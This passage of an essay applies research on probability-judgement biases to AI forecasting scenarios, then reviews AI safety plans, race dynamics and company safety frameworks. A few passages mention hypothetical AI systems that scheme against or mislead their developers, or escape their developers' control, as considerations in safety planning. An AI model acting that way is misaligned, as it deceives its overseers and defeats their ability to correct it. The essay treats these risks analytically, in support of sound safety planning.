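Hertwig and Gigerenzer are right that the format of the question matters, as Tversky and Kahneman had already found. In their health survey, 65% of students committed the fallacy when they estimated percentages, 25% when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11% when they also estimated how many were over 55 before judging the combination. But these students judged the short and long descriptions side by side. Kahneman and Tversky later found that counting people did not remove the effect when separate groups each judged one description. Hertwig replied that "bank tellers and feminists" might mean everyone in either category, as "friends and colleagues"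 does when it describes party guests.

The two sides then ran experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman tested both the disputed phrase and an unambiguous one, "bank tellers and are feminists". Each group of participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. The researchers also varied how many other categories, such as schoolteachers, each participant judged. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the version without other categories, with 1,032 participants and an analysis plan registered in advance.

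| Average estimate out of 100 | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and feminists | Bank tellers and are feminists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mellers and colleagues, one other category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, no other category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, five other categories | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, no other category | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

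In 2001, the clearer phrase removed the effect only when people judged nothing else. In the larger replication, the effect remained, and people gave nearly the same answer for both phrases. The ambiguity of "and" is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

Added detail does not always make a story seem more likely. Both teams also described James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family. In the replication, people estimated that 18.4 out of 100 men like him were Republicans and that 15.2 were both Republicans and artists. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that this happened because James seemed less typical of an artist than Linda did of a feminist.

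A well-fitting detail can thus make a description seem more likely even when the wording is clear and people answer with numbers, but not every added detail necessarily will. Tversky and Kahneman say that they designed their problems to produce errors and that the results don't show how common such errors are. The later experiments used personality sketches, so they support the Istanbul result only indirectly.

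### Which estimate was wrong?

The Istanbul experiment has another weakness, which clearer wording would not fix. Each forecaster read only one version, so no individual gave a story a higher probability than its own outline. Forecasters who read only about a break in relations may not have thought of Poland. Those who read the longer version learned of a route to the break and could reasonably take it into account, so both groups may have answered sensibly based on what came to mind.

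The two averages still break the conjunction rule, so they can't both be right. But 0.14% may have been too low and 0.47% about right. Tversky and Kahneman's account is consistent with this, since they describe the earthquake as a reminder of how a disastrous flood could happen.

Hertwig noticed a similar pattern in the experiments with Mellers and Kahneman. Adding five other categories cut the estimate for "bank tellers" from 21.4 to 14.3, while the estimate for "bank tellers and are feminists" hardly changed (21.8 and 22.8). The conjunction effect appeared because the estimate for the shorter description fell. Hertwig calls experiments that compare separate groups "strange animals" and advises caution in drawing conclusions from them.

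People can also find the detailed version more likely when they judge both versions, which a forgotten cause can't explain. In 1980, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final. Of these, 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "Borg will lose the first set". When physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, they put an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom listed on its own in 91% of cases. Nearly all of them confirmed afterwards that they had understood that the patient could have symptoms besides the one listed.

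Someone reading an AI scenario can make the same comparison deliberately. Suppose a reader gives a 2% chance to the US and China agreeing a pause, then reads a detailed story of how they do it and gives that story 5%. The reader has to change one of the numbers. If the story revealed a realistic route that the reader had overlooked, the chance of a pause should rise to at least 5%. If the story was merely easy to picture, the 5% should fall. (Support theory, an account of how people judge descriptions of events, deals with the way that listing an event's causes changes its judged probability.)

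### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Naming a possible event tends to make people think it more likely, according to Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006). Imagining it has a similar effect. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) reports asking 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Carroll attributes this to *availability*, the tendency to judge an event more likely when it comes to mind more easily.

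In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

The effect also extends to people's own lives. In an experiment described in a book chapter that Reynolds co-wrote, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested. The participants then believed more strongly that it could happen to them.

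Koehler reviewed such studies in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a different cause. To imagine or explain an event, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for what they know. On this view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. Reading a scenario is arguably such a task. For example, readers can't follow what treaty inspectors do in chapter three without accepting that the treaty was signed in chapter two.

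This is consistent with the experiments on zips and tax policy, where explaining how something works made people less sure that they understood it. Explaining why Carter might win starts from the assumption that he does. An author who writes out a scenario both explains how things work and assumes the outcome, so they could finish knowing that the inspection scheme is poorly worked out but believing more firmly that the treaty will happen. In Carroll's experiments, students who also explained the imagined event gave the same predictions as those who only imagined it, so explaining did not correct the effect of imagining.

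Carroll's experiment also suggests a remedy, since students who imagined Ford winning shifted their predictions toward him. A scenario's author could write an equally full story in which the treaty fails and estimate the odds only after finishing both stories. This would make both outcomes easy to imagine, though the author would still have to judge which was more likely.

### "How do we know this detail?"

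Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about human reasoning and the dangers of AI, applied the Istanbul experiment to futurists in a 2007 essay, *Burdensome Details*. He argues that if detail makes stories more convincing, we should expect futurists to produce histories of the future that seem far more plausible than is justified, and audiences to accept a large set of claims because a few central ones are strong.

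Yudkowsky describes a man captivated by a theory that universes replicate through black holes, and that they have evolved to make advanced civilisations manufacture those black holes. Yudkowsky pointed out that universes are more likely to replicate for *any* reason than for that one. The man had counted arguments that universes replicate as support for the whole story.

To avoid this, Yudkowsky would have readers take a story apart and ask of each detail how anyone knows it. If a futurist describes China breaking an arms-control agreement and starting a nanotechnology race, the reader should ask why it would be China. He also suggests treating improbability as a quantity that accumulates, measured in bits:

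improbability = −log₂(probability)

We can measure how unlikely a claim is in bits, where each bit halves its probability. A claim with a 1 in 2 chance has 1 bit, and a claim with a 1 in 16 chance has 4. If the claims are independent, their bits add up to 5, so the chance that both are true is 1 in 32. Someone who averages the bits instead gets 2.5, or about 1 in 6, and so thinks the two claims together are more likely than the 1 in 16 claim alone.

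Yudkowsky's rougher rule, that the Istanbul forecasters should have reacted to the word "and" by cutting their estimate at least fourfold, is harder to defend. Estimates for the longer versions were 3.4 times those for the shorter ones for the diplomatic break, but only 1.6 times for oil and 1.4 times for the flood. The right size of cut also depends on the detail. If two governments have agreed to mutual inspections, adding that they appoint inspectors should barely lower the estimate, while naming the month in which they sign should lower it a great deal.

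The rule also assumes that the estimate for the more detailed scenario is the one to correct. A commenter on Yudkowsky's companion post, *Conjunction Fallacy*, noted that forecasters who know about the bias still can't tell whether their estimate for the detailed scenario is too high or their estimate for the simpler one is too low. Yudkowsky makes a better suggestion in his essay, that forecasters think of various reasons why the superpowers might break off relations, and only then estimate the chance that they will.

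Critics have since applied the argument to AI forecasts, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did with *AI 2027*. A commenter on *Burdensome Details* had already offered the usual defence, which is that people who write detailed futures seldom mean that exactly this will happen, only that something like it will. The commenter adds that many people grasp a concrete example more easily than an abstract claim. *Frankenstein* had almost no chance of coming true as written, yet it conveys the danger of reckless experiments better than a general warning would. The commenter admits, however, that some readers will mistake the invented details for the claim.

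This defence works if the author says what counts as "something like it". A story in which Washington and Beijing sign a treaty in 2029 might illustrate the claim that they will sign one that year, that they will sign one eventually, or that some group of countries will somehow limit AI development. These claims have very different probabilities, and evidence for the broadest one gives little support to the 2029 date.

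## When does listing the parts of an event raise or lower its judged probability?

Reading about an invasion of Poland may have reminded some of the Istanbul forecasters of a way for diplomatic relations to collapse. *Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, treats such reminders as a normal part of judging probability. The theory assumes that people give probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities.

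*Unpacking* means replacing a short description with a list of the event's parts, causes or forms. For example, "death due to an accident" becomes "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident". Because the list includes "any other accident", both descriptions cover the same deaths and should get the same probability. The Polish story, by contrast, left out every diplomatic break without an invasion.

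### How support theory works

According to the theory, people compare the evidence that comes to mind for a hypothesis, which is its *support*, with the evidence for the alternative. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, give the formula:

judged P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Here H is the hypothesis, A is the alternative and s is the support for each. Suppose someone has 3 units of support for "an accident" and 7 for "some other cause". They will put the chance of an accident at 3/10, or 30%. If a list of accidents raises the support for "an accident" to 5, their estimate rises to 5/12, or about 42%. If a list of diseases instead raises the support for "some other cause" to 12, their estimate falls to 3/15, or 20%.

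Listing the parts of an event can raise its judged probability by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked, or by drawing their attention to ones they already knew. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, compare this to the measured length of a coastline, which increases as the map gets more detailed.

### Four outcomes that added up to 164%

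Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv a description of a 67-year-old retired farmer in hospital with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of just one outcome.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
| --- | --- |
| He dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| He survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| He lives for more than ten years | 69% |
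| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these must happen, so the estimates should add up to 100%. Naming one outcome probably drew attention to it while the other three stayed lumped together as "everything else". The physicians can't have forgotten that a patient might live for five years. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

To test whether people simply overrate whatever they are asked about, the researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the chance that the farmer would survive his hospital stay (78% on average), and half estimated the chance that he would die during it (21%). These add up to 99%, so the excess disappeared when there were only two outcomes and neither was described more specifically than the other.

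In another experiment, 59 junior doctors at Stanford considered a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Some saw a short list of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and they gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. Others saw a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease, and they gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The first group gave gastroenteritis 31%, and the second gave it 16%. The doctors surely knew about appendicitis, but many seem to have given it too little weight when the list didn't name it.

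Lists can change decisions too. Medical students read about a patient with a fever and a headache. Some saw one possible diagnosis, sinusitis, and others saw five. Of those who saw only sinusitis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who saw all five. Listing also affected experienced auditors at large international accounting firms, who judged a hypothesis about a client more than twice as likely when researchers split it into four.

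### Missing branches

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Engineers use fault trees for systems such as nuclear reactors, where serious accidents are too rare to count. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when branches are missing from a tree of reasons why a car won't start. They give the figures in a later paper, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

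One group of students saw a tree with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The groups with shorter trees should have included the missing branches' share in "all other problems".

| Tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to match the full tree |
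| --- | --- | --- |
| Full tree | 7.8% | – |
| Without starting system, ignition and mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Without battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches still listed. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43% in the first of the shorter trees. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shorter tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

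Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully. The bias seems to come mainly from availability, since causes missing from the tree don't easily come to mind. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) separated availability from other explanations and found that uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to adds to the bias.

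The "needed" figures come from the students who saw the full tree, not from garage records, so they may be wrong too. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch into two made people think that branch was more important, so the full tree also shaped the answers. The experiment shows that the groups were inconsistent, but it didn't measure how often batteries fail.

The same could easily happen with AI scenarios. For example, readers who assign probabilities to the British Government Office for Science's five futures will probably leave too little for outcomes not on the list.

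Listing the ways a plan could fail can also make failure seem more likely, even when the list is meant to reassure. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends a plan to bury nuclear waste in salt by going through all the improbable ways the waste could leak. The audience might leave thinking, "I didn't realize there were that many things that could go wrong."

### Lists that make an event seem less likely

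Support theory, in its original form, predicts that unpacking an event will raise its judged probability or leave it unchanged. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski found a case where unpacking lowered it. They told students about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely she was to hate some types of pets. For some students, the question instead named a typical example of a pet that a child might hate ("tarantulas or some other types of pets"), and for others it named an atypical one ("horses or some other types of pets").

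The study used several questions like this with 162 students. Their average estimate was 56.2% without an example, 57.3% with a typical one and 44.6% with an atypical one. Students who instead memorised the atypical example beforehand, in a word list, gave an average of 55.0%, so the example lowered estimates only when it was part of the question.

*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) also found that listing typical examples had no effect on the estimate, while listing atypical ones lowered it. In its best-known case, people thought "death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than "death from a disease". *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai) explains that people may think about the listed examples instead of those that would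 otherwise come to mind, such as cancer. An atypical example can still raise the estimate if it makes the event seem very likely.

The same paper also reports four experiments, with 1,115 people, that compared lists of similar and diverse examples. An Italian businessman is as likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" as "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", because both include every European city. Overall, people gave higher probabilities to descriptions with diverse examples, like the first.

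A longer description can also make an event seem less likely. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which unpacking often lowered an event's judged probability, especially when the details already came easily to mind. The longer description reminded people of nothing new but was harder to take in, and they seem to have treated that difficulty as a sign that the event was unlikely.

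These results fit together if a list can remind people of some strong possibilities while distracting them from others, and can also make the description clumsy. For example, a writer who wants to convince readers that AI could cause a catastrophe might add self-replicating nanomachines to a list of more familiar routes, such as cyberattacks. Adding a route can't make a catastrophe less likely, but readers who dwell on the nanomachines and forget about the cyberattacks may come away less worried.

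### Putting a number on each cause

Listing causes also has a different effect when each cause is given its own probability. In an experiment from *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022), 376 people read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. They then rated how likely infection was on a slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely".

| What people read besides the 58% total | Average rating out of 100 |
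| --- | --- |
| One type of flea causes all the infections | 56 |
| Seven types of flea can cause the infection | 61 |
| Seven types can cause it, each with its own small percentage | 48 |

Listing the causes without percentages raised the rating, as support theory predicts, but adding the percentages lowered it below the rating for a single cause. In another experiment, one group read that a medicine gave 70% of users a headache through one protein. A second group also read that it gave 0.001% of users a headache through another protein. The second group rated a headache as less likely (6.9 out of 10, compared with 7.5), although the total chance they were given was slightly higher.

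Karmarkar and Kupor think that people who see several small probabilities start thinking of reasons why the outcome won't happen, and then combine these impressions by something closer to averaging than adding. When each cause had a percentage, 16% of the thoughts participants wrote down were about why the outcome was unlikely, compared with 10% when there was a single cause.

The slider showed no numbers, so a rating of 48 doesn't mean that people thought the chance was 48%. They had just read that it was 58%, and the effect may be on how likely 58% feels. The effect still influenced people's choices. When the risk of infection was 74%, people who saw it divided among nine types of flea ordered about 6.9 grams of a protective spice, while those who saw one type ordered about 7.6 grams.

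### Listing the parts of a job

Listing subtasks affects time estimates in a similar way. People usually underestimate how long a job will take, which is called the *planning fallacy*. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans (2004) asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy gifts for gave longer estimates. Moher reports in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* that breaking a task into steps also reduces the planning fallacy.

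The choice of subtasks to mention also affects estimates of how long a task will take. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked 152 students how long they would need to format a dictionary entry. Mentioning a quick part of the job, adding italics and bold type, shortened their estimates. Students who read about a slow part, inserting phonetic symbols, gave the longest estimates. In a second experiment, students estimated how long they would take to get ready for a date. They gave longer estimates if the question mentioned taking off their jogging clothes, which comes first, than if it mentioned putting on the clothes they had chosen, which comes last. Mentioning typical parts of a task had no effect.

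The basic effect is not entirely reliable either. Huang (2021) found no evidence that unpacking a to-do list reduced the planning fallacy. Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty was *aleatory*, meaning it came from chance rather than a lack of knowledge.

If these results apply to AI plans, estimates of how long it takes to set up data centre inspections will depend on which subtasks the plan names. Listing "hire staff and draft the forms" could make the job sound quick, while listing "invent a sensor that the owner can't tamper with" should make the same job sound slow.

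### One AI outcome in three forms

Many people who write AI plans hope that in 2035 the US and China will both enforce a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. An author could describe this outcome in three ways, using invented but consistent numbers.

| Form | Description | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare outcome | Both countries enforce a cap in 2035 | 24% |
| Alternative routes | They do so under a treaty (12%), through separate national laws (8%) or in some other way (4%) | 12 + 8 + 4 = 24% |
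| Steps that must all succeed | They open talks (40%), sign a treaty (50%), bring it into force (75%) and still enforce it in 2035 (80%) | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 12% |

The routes in the second row don't overlap, so their probabilities can be added. In the third row, each percentage is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded. These steps describe only the treaty route, so their combined probability is 12%, not 24%.

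Readers given only the bare outcome could estimate its probability too low or too high. A reader who thinks only of a treaty might have 12 units of support for a cap and 76 against it, and so estimate 12/88, or about 14%. This is too low because the reader has forgotten national laws. Another reader might forget some of the ways a treaty could collapse, and estimate too high.

Listing the routes without percentages should raise the first reader's estimate. If the list restores exactly the support they had overlooked, their estimate will be the correct 24/100. If seeing the routes in print also makes them seem more plausible, support might rise to 36 and the estimate to 36/112, or about 32%. Starting the list with an obscure route, such as a ruling by an international court, could lower the estimate by distracting the reader from the treaty. Adding the percentages would probably make a cap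 feel less likely than a plain "24%" does, even with the total printed beside them. If separate groups each judged one route, their estimates would probably add up to more than 24%, as the physicians' did.

**The list of steps** will probably lead readers to estimate too high. Each step follows naturally from the one before, and three of the four are at least as likely as not. Someone who averages the four percentages, as most people did in Irvine's study, gets 61%, about five times the right answer. The flea experiment gives no reason to expect the opposite error, because each type of flea was enough to cause an infection on its own, while here every step has to succeed. (A reader can also make a different mistake by taking 12% as the chance of *any* cap, which is half the correct figure.)

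The same four-step plan looks worse if the author lists the ways it could fail. The talks might never open (60%), they might open but produce no treaty (20%), the treaty might never come into force (5%), or it might collapse before 2035 (3%). These add up to 88%, which leaves the same 12% chance of success. But the author has now unpacked the alternative, so support theory predicts a lower estimate of success. An author can therefore raise or lower readers' estimates without changing any of the probabilities.

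### When does a list improve the estimate?

A reader whose estimate changes after seeing a list may have learned something or may only have reacted to the wording. To tell which, we need an independent standard to compare the estimate with. The Tel Aviv physicians' estimates could be compared with the medical literature, and they were too high for every outcome the researchers named. Time estimates can be compared with how long the job takes. But because most people guess too low, a longer estimate may be more accurate even if the person understands the job no better.

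Nobody has records of past AI treaties to check estimates against, but readers can list the ways they think an outcome could happen before reading an author's list. If the author's list adds no realistic possibilities to their own, any change in their probability estimate probably comes from the wording.

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail, and to unpack the alternatives to a diagnosis they favour. For the computing cap, that means listing the ways it could fail as carefully as the ways it could succeed. Making all the probabilities add up to 100% also helps, since nobody could then give the farmer's four outcomes a total of 164%. But it doesn't reveal missing possibilities. The students with the shorter fault trees also had to make their numbers add up to 100, and they still left far too little for "all other problems". Readers need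 to think of further possibilities before deciding how much probability to leave for that category.

A list of steps can also correct an estimate, usually by lowering it. Suppose a reader assumed that any signed treaty comes into force, and so put the treaty route at 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16%. In the third form of the example, they read that governments sometimes sign treaties and never ratify them. If they accept the 75% for that step, their estimate should fall to 12%. A reader who had already allowed for this should stay at 12%, however many paragraphs the author spends on the ratification debate.

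## What do AI plans leave out, and how does writing them as scenarios expose it?

Many AI policy proposals don't spell out their steps, so readers can't check them. In 2025 the AI Futures Project suggested a remedy it calls *scenario scrutiny*, which is to try to write a plausible, detailed story in which the policy succeeds. It recommends that the writer keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that all the actors have already done whatever best serves their interests, given their constraints and what the others are doing.

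The second question is especially useful for agreements. Suppose two governments promise not to build superintelligence. A secret project would be worth 100 to a government that got away with it, and discovery would cost that government 50. If inspectors have a probability p of finding the project, the expected value of cheating is

100 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 100 − 150p.

Cheating therefore pays unless p is above two-thirds. An author who writes "both sides keep their promise" needs inspectors at least that good, a harsher penalty, or a reason why a government would pass up the gain. (The AI Futures Project designed Plan A's treaty to hold even if each side expects the other to cheat, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.)

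The group considers it a big red flag if nobody can write a story in which a policy solves the hard problems. But a plausible success story doesn't show that the policy is good. The group compares such a story to the blueprint and cost estimates that a construction firm submits with its bid. These help the client reject unrealistic bids, but the client doesn't have to hire every firm that supplies them.

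### Weaknesses that a story can expose

Writing some proposals as scenarios shows that they sound good but have little content. The group's example is a call for democratic, multinational development of AGI. To write this as a story, an author has to decide which countries take part, how they vote, and what happens if they vote to stop and the country with the data centres refuses. An author who can't answer these questions may only have meant that democracy is good. The group calls such phrases "applause lights", though it adds that some proposals for multinational development do have substance.

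Writing a story can also reveal a bad analogy. Past automation created new jobs, so governments might plan to retrain the workers whom AGI displaces. In a story where AI does all office work, an accountant could retrain as an electrician. But AI would also be doing robotics research, and the resulting robots might soon take the electrician's job too. Retraining could still work if robotics advances slowly or if customers insist on dealing with people. The writer then has to defend one of those claims, because the history of automation is no longer enough to show that retraining will work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted that the new jobs will be "very people-centric".

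Writing a plan as a story makes its optimistic assumptions easier to find, because readers can stop at any point and ask "what if?" The group suggests asking what happens if AI is much harder to make safe than expected, if the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator, or if AI takes long enough to arrive that China can build its own chip industry.

Two parts of a plan may also contradict each other, as when the group's own story had countries agree to a pause before anyone could verify it. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research noticed a similar problem in his own proposal, *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He imagined a company that would delay its work by three months at most, but he also wanted companies to accept up to double the cost in ordinary uses to keep their AI systems' written reasoning understandable to people. As he points out,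 a company that won't wait longer than three months may not pay for that either.

Finally, a policy may work as intended and still miss the main problem. The group tests legal liability, which would make developers pay for harm their systems cause, against the events of *AI 2027*. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI system that speeds up its research 50-fold, but it can't tell whether the system has the goals its developers intended. A Chinese rival is two months behind, so OpenBrain will lose its lead if it shuts the system down, but it may lose control of the system if it carries on. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter OpenBrain from carrying on, partly because a company that loses control of such a system may not expect any court to be around afterwards.

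A supporter of liability could reply that misuse by criminals is a more likely danger, or that liability was meant to solve only part of the problem. The group accepts both replies. It suggests that the supporter then describe a future in which liability makes the difference, and ask how likely that future is and how contrived the story had to be to reach it.

### "Win the race", and then what?

The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement, described in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, linked to a letter with a five-point plan for winning. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what the winner does next.

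The story can begin when an American company unveils AGI, a year or two ahead of China. Other countries now know that AGI is possible, can copy or steal much of the method, and have a strong reason to hurry. Gwern expects Xi Jinping to declare a national emergency and start racing. The US then has perhaps a year before its rivals catch up, and it has to use that year for something. The left column below lists options that Gwern considers, and the right column applies the group's two questions to them.

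| What the US does with its lead | What the story then has to explain |
| --- | --- |
| Hacks Chinese AI projects | Why China can't rebuild them, and why it doesn't retaliate |
| Seeks a UN ban and bombs the projects | Why China doesn't veto the ban, and why a president would risk nuclear war |
| Shares or licenses AGI to China | Why China stops developing its own |
| Enjoys the economic growth | What the US has gained once Chinese AGI arrives |
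| Asks its AGI systems what to do | What they could suggest that the government would be willing to carry out |

Gwern calls the last option "an unserious response" if the government has already ruled out the only workable plans left. An adviser may support the race because they would use the lead for sabotage, but the president who makes that decision may choose something easier.

Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects. The mathematician John von Neumann's answer was to bomb Moscow before the Soviet Union could catch up. In theory that could have preserved the American nuclear monopoly, but it was never going to happen.

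Someone who favours racing can object that a year's lead could grow much larger if AGI speeds up AI research. This is a serious objection to Gwern's assumption that rivals will catch up, but the US would still have to decide what to do with its lead. Coming first without a plan may also be better than coming second. Gwern's question shows that the case for racing is incomplete, but not that it is wrong.

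*Contain and verify*, a post about how the competition between the US and China could end, argues, more hopefully, that what either country would need to win for good would also help the two cooperate and avoid the race. For example, reliable knowledge of where the other side's AI chips are would presumably help with both winning and cooperating.

### Plans that use a different AI for each objection

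Eliezer Yudkowsky complains, in Rob Bensinger's summary, that vague plans for aligning AI (making it pursue the goals its developers intend) can survive objections that would defeat any specific version. If a critic objects that an AI safe enough for the plan would be useless, the planner imagines a more capable one, then imagines a weaker one when another critic objects that the AI would be dangerous. Each reply sounds reasonable, but the planner has never described a single AI that meets both objections.

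The problem can be put as an inequality. Let u be the lowest level of ability at which the AI could do its job, and s the highest level at which the planner's safety measures still work. The plan needs an AI somewhere between the two, so it can succeed only if

u ≤ s.

A plan might have AI do safety research while people check its work. An AI that only summarises papers is easy to check but may not contribute enough. One that invents methods its supervisors don't understand might solve the problem, but they could no longer tell whether it was misleading them. There may be a useful level in between, but nobody can debate that until the planner says which tasks the AI will do.

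Vagueness also makes criticism much longer. Yudkowsky's 2018 objections to an approach by the researcher Paul Christiano were long partly because he had to consider several possible versions of it, each of which he thought would fail for a different reason.

Describing the circumstances in which developers will use the AI can also show that a plan needs more time than they will have. Yudkowsky expects the first developers of AGI to have to act quickly, and he thinks many plans would take too long. Once the time pressure is spelled out, people who disagree about it can argue about it directly.

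### What AI companies' plans specify

In his January 2025 post, Hobbhahn called on AI companies to publish detailed plans so that governments, academics and others could criticise them, leaving out only secret information. He thought that AI might replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, and that it was becoming irresponsible to act without a clear plan. He considered the companies' existing safety policies a good start but not detailed enough.

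Hobbhahn's own sketch has two minimum requirements. Developers must protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) from theft, and the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be successfully scheming against them. He also lists his assumptions, including that the companies' leaders are trustworthy and that no war derails the work. He considers the sketch far from sufficient and writes that each section could be its own 50-page report.

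Commenters on *What's the short timeline plan?* found more gaps. One noted that Hobbhahn assumes governments won't react in time, so his plan leaves out most of the work of getting them to act. Others asked what happens after the first aligned AGI, when someone else steals or reproduces it. This is Gwern's question, applied to a company instead of a country. Another 2025 post, *Planning for extreme AI risks*, first sets out assumptions about an imaginary company called Magma and considers where it might end up before describing a plan.

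By 2026 several companies had published fuller safety frameworks. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. The index found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. The best grade for "existential safety", which includes a company's strategy for preventing catastrophe, was a D+.

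| Company | A gap that the reviewers identified |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Some thresholds are qualitative, with no number tied to a level of risk |
| OpenAI | Leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | It is unclear who can halt a release without the executives' agreement |
| xAI | No procedure connects crossing a danger threshold to the decision to release |
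| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | They have published no framework |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against AI risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The French company Mistral, which received the lowest score, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. These are good reasons to treat the letter grades with caution, but they matter less for the gaps in the table, since anyone can check whether a framework names the person who can stop a release.

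Writing a plan as a story makes it hard to leave out who makes the decisions. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post argued that every scenario implies answers about who may decide and who can override whom, and that many scenarios fail because nobody has the authority the story needs. Someone writing a story about Google DeepMind halting a dangerous release would have to say who gave the order.

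The companies' statements about a pause have similar gaps. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None of the three has defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would settle disputes.

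Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is more specific. The May 2026 version sets dates for its goals, such as developing by January 2027 a way of testing its safeguards that outperforms the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic also records changes to the roadmap, such as moving the first phase of some ambitious security research from May to September 2026 to work on a broader security upgrade.

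These dates let critics test the plan with a story and find a possible gap that a roadmap without dates would hide. Anthropic thinks that its AI systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. Its target for the broader security upgrade is July 2027. If automation arrives in February, the company will have systems that are extremely valuable to thieves five months before its defences are due. The gap may turn out smaller, because Anthropic expects to have met "most" of its goals by then and has moved resources to the security upgrade.

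Even a threshold with a number in it can be vague. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (first published as Anthropic, 2023), from February 2026, included a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. Productivity would probably double first, because progress in capabilities also depends on computing power. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities.

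### The Paris Call

In November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Developers promise to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The declaration sets no deadlines.

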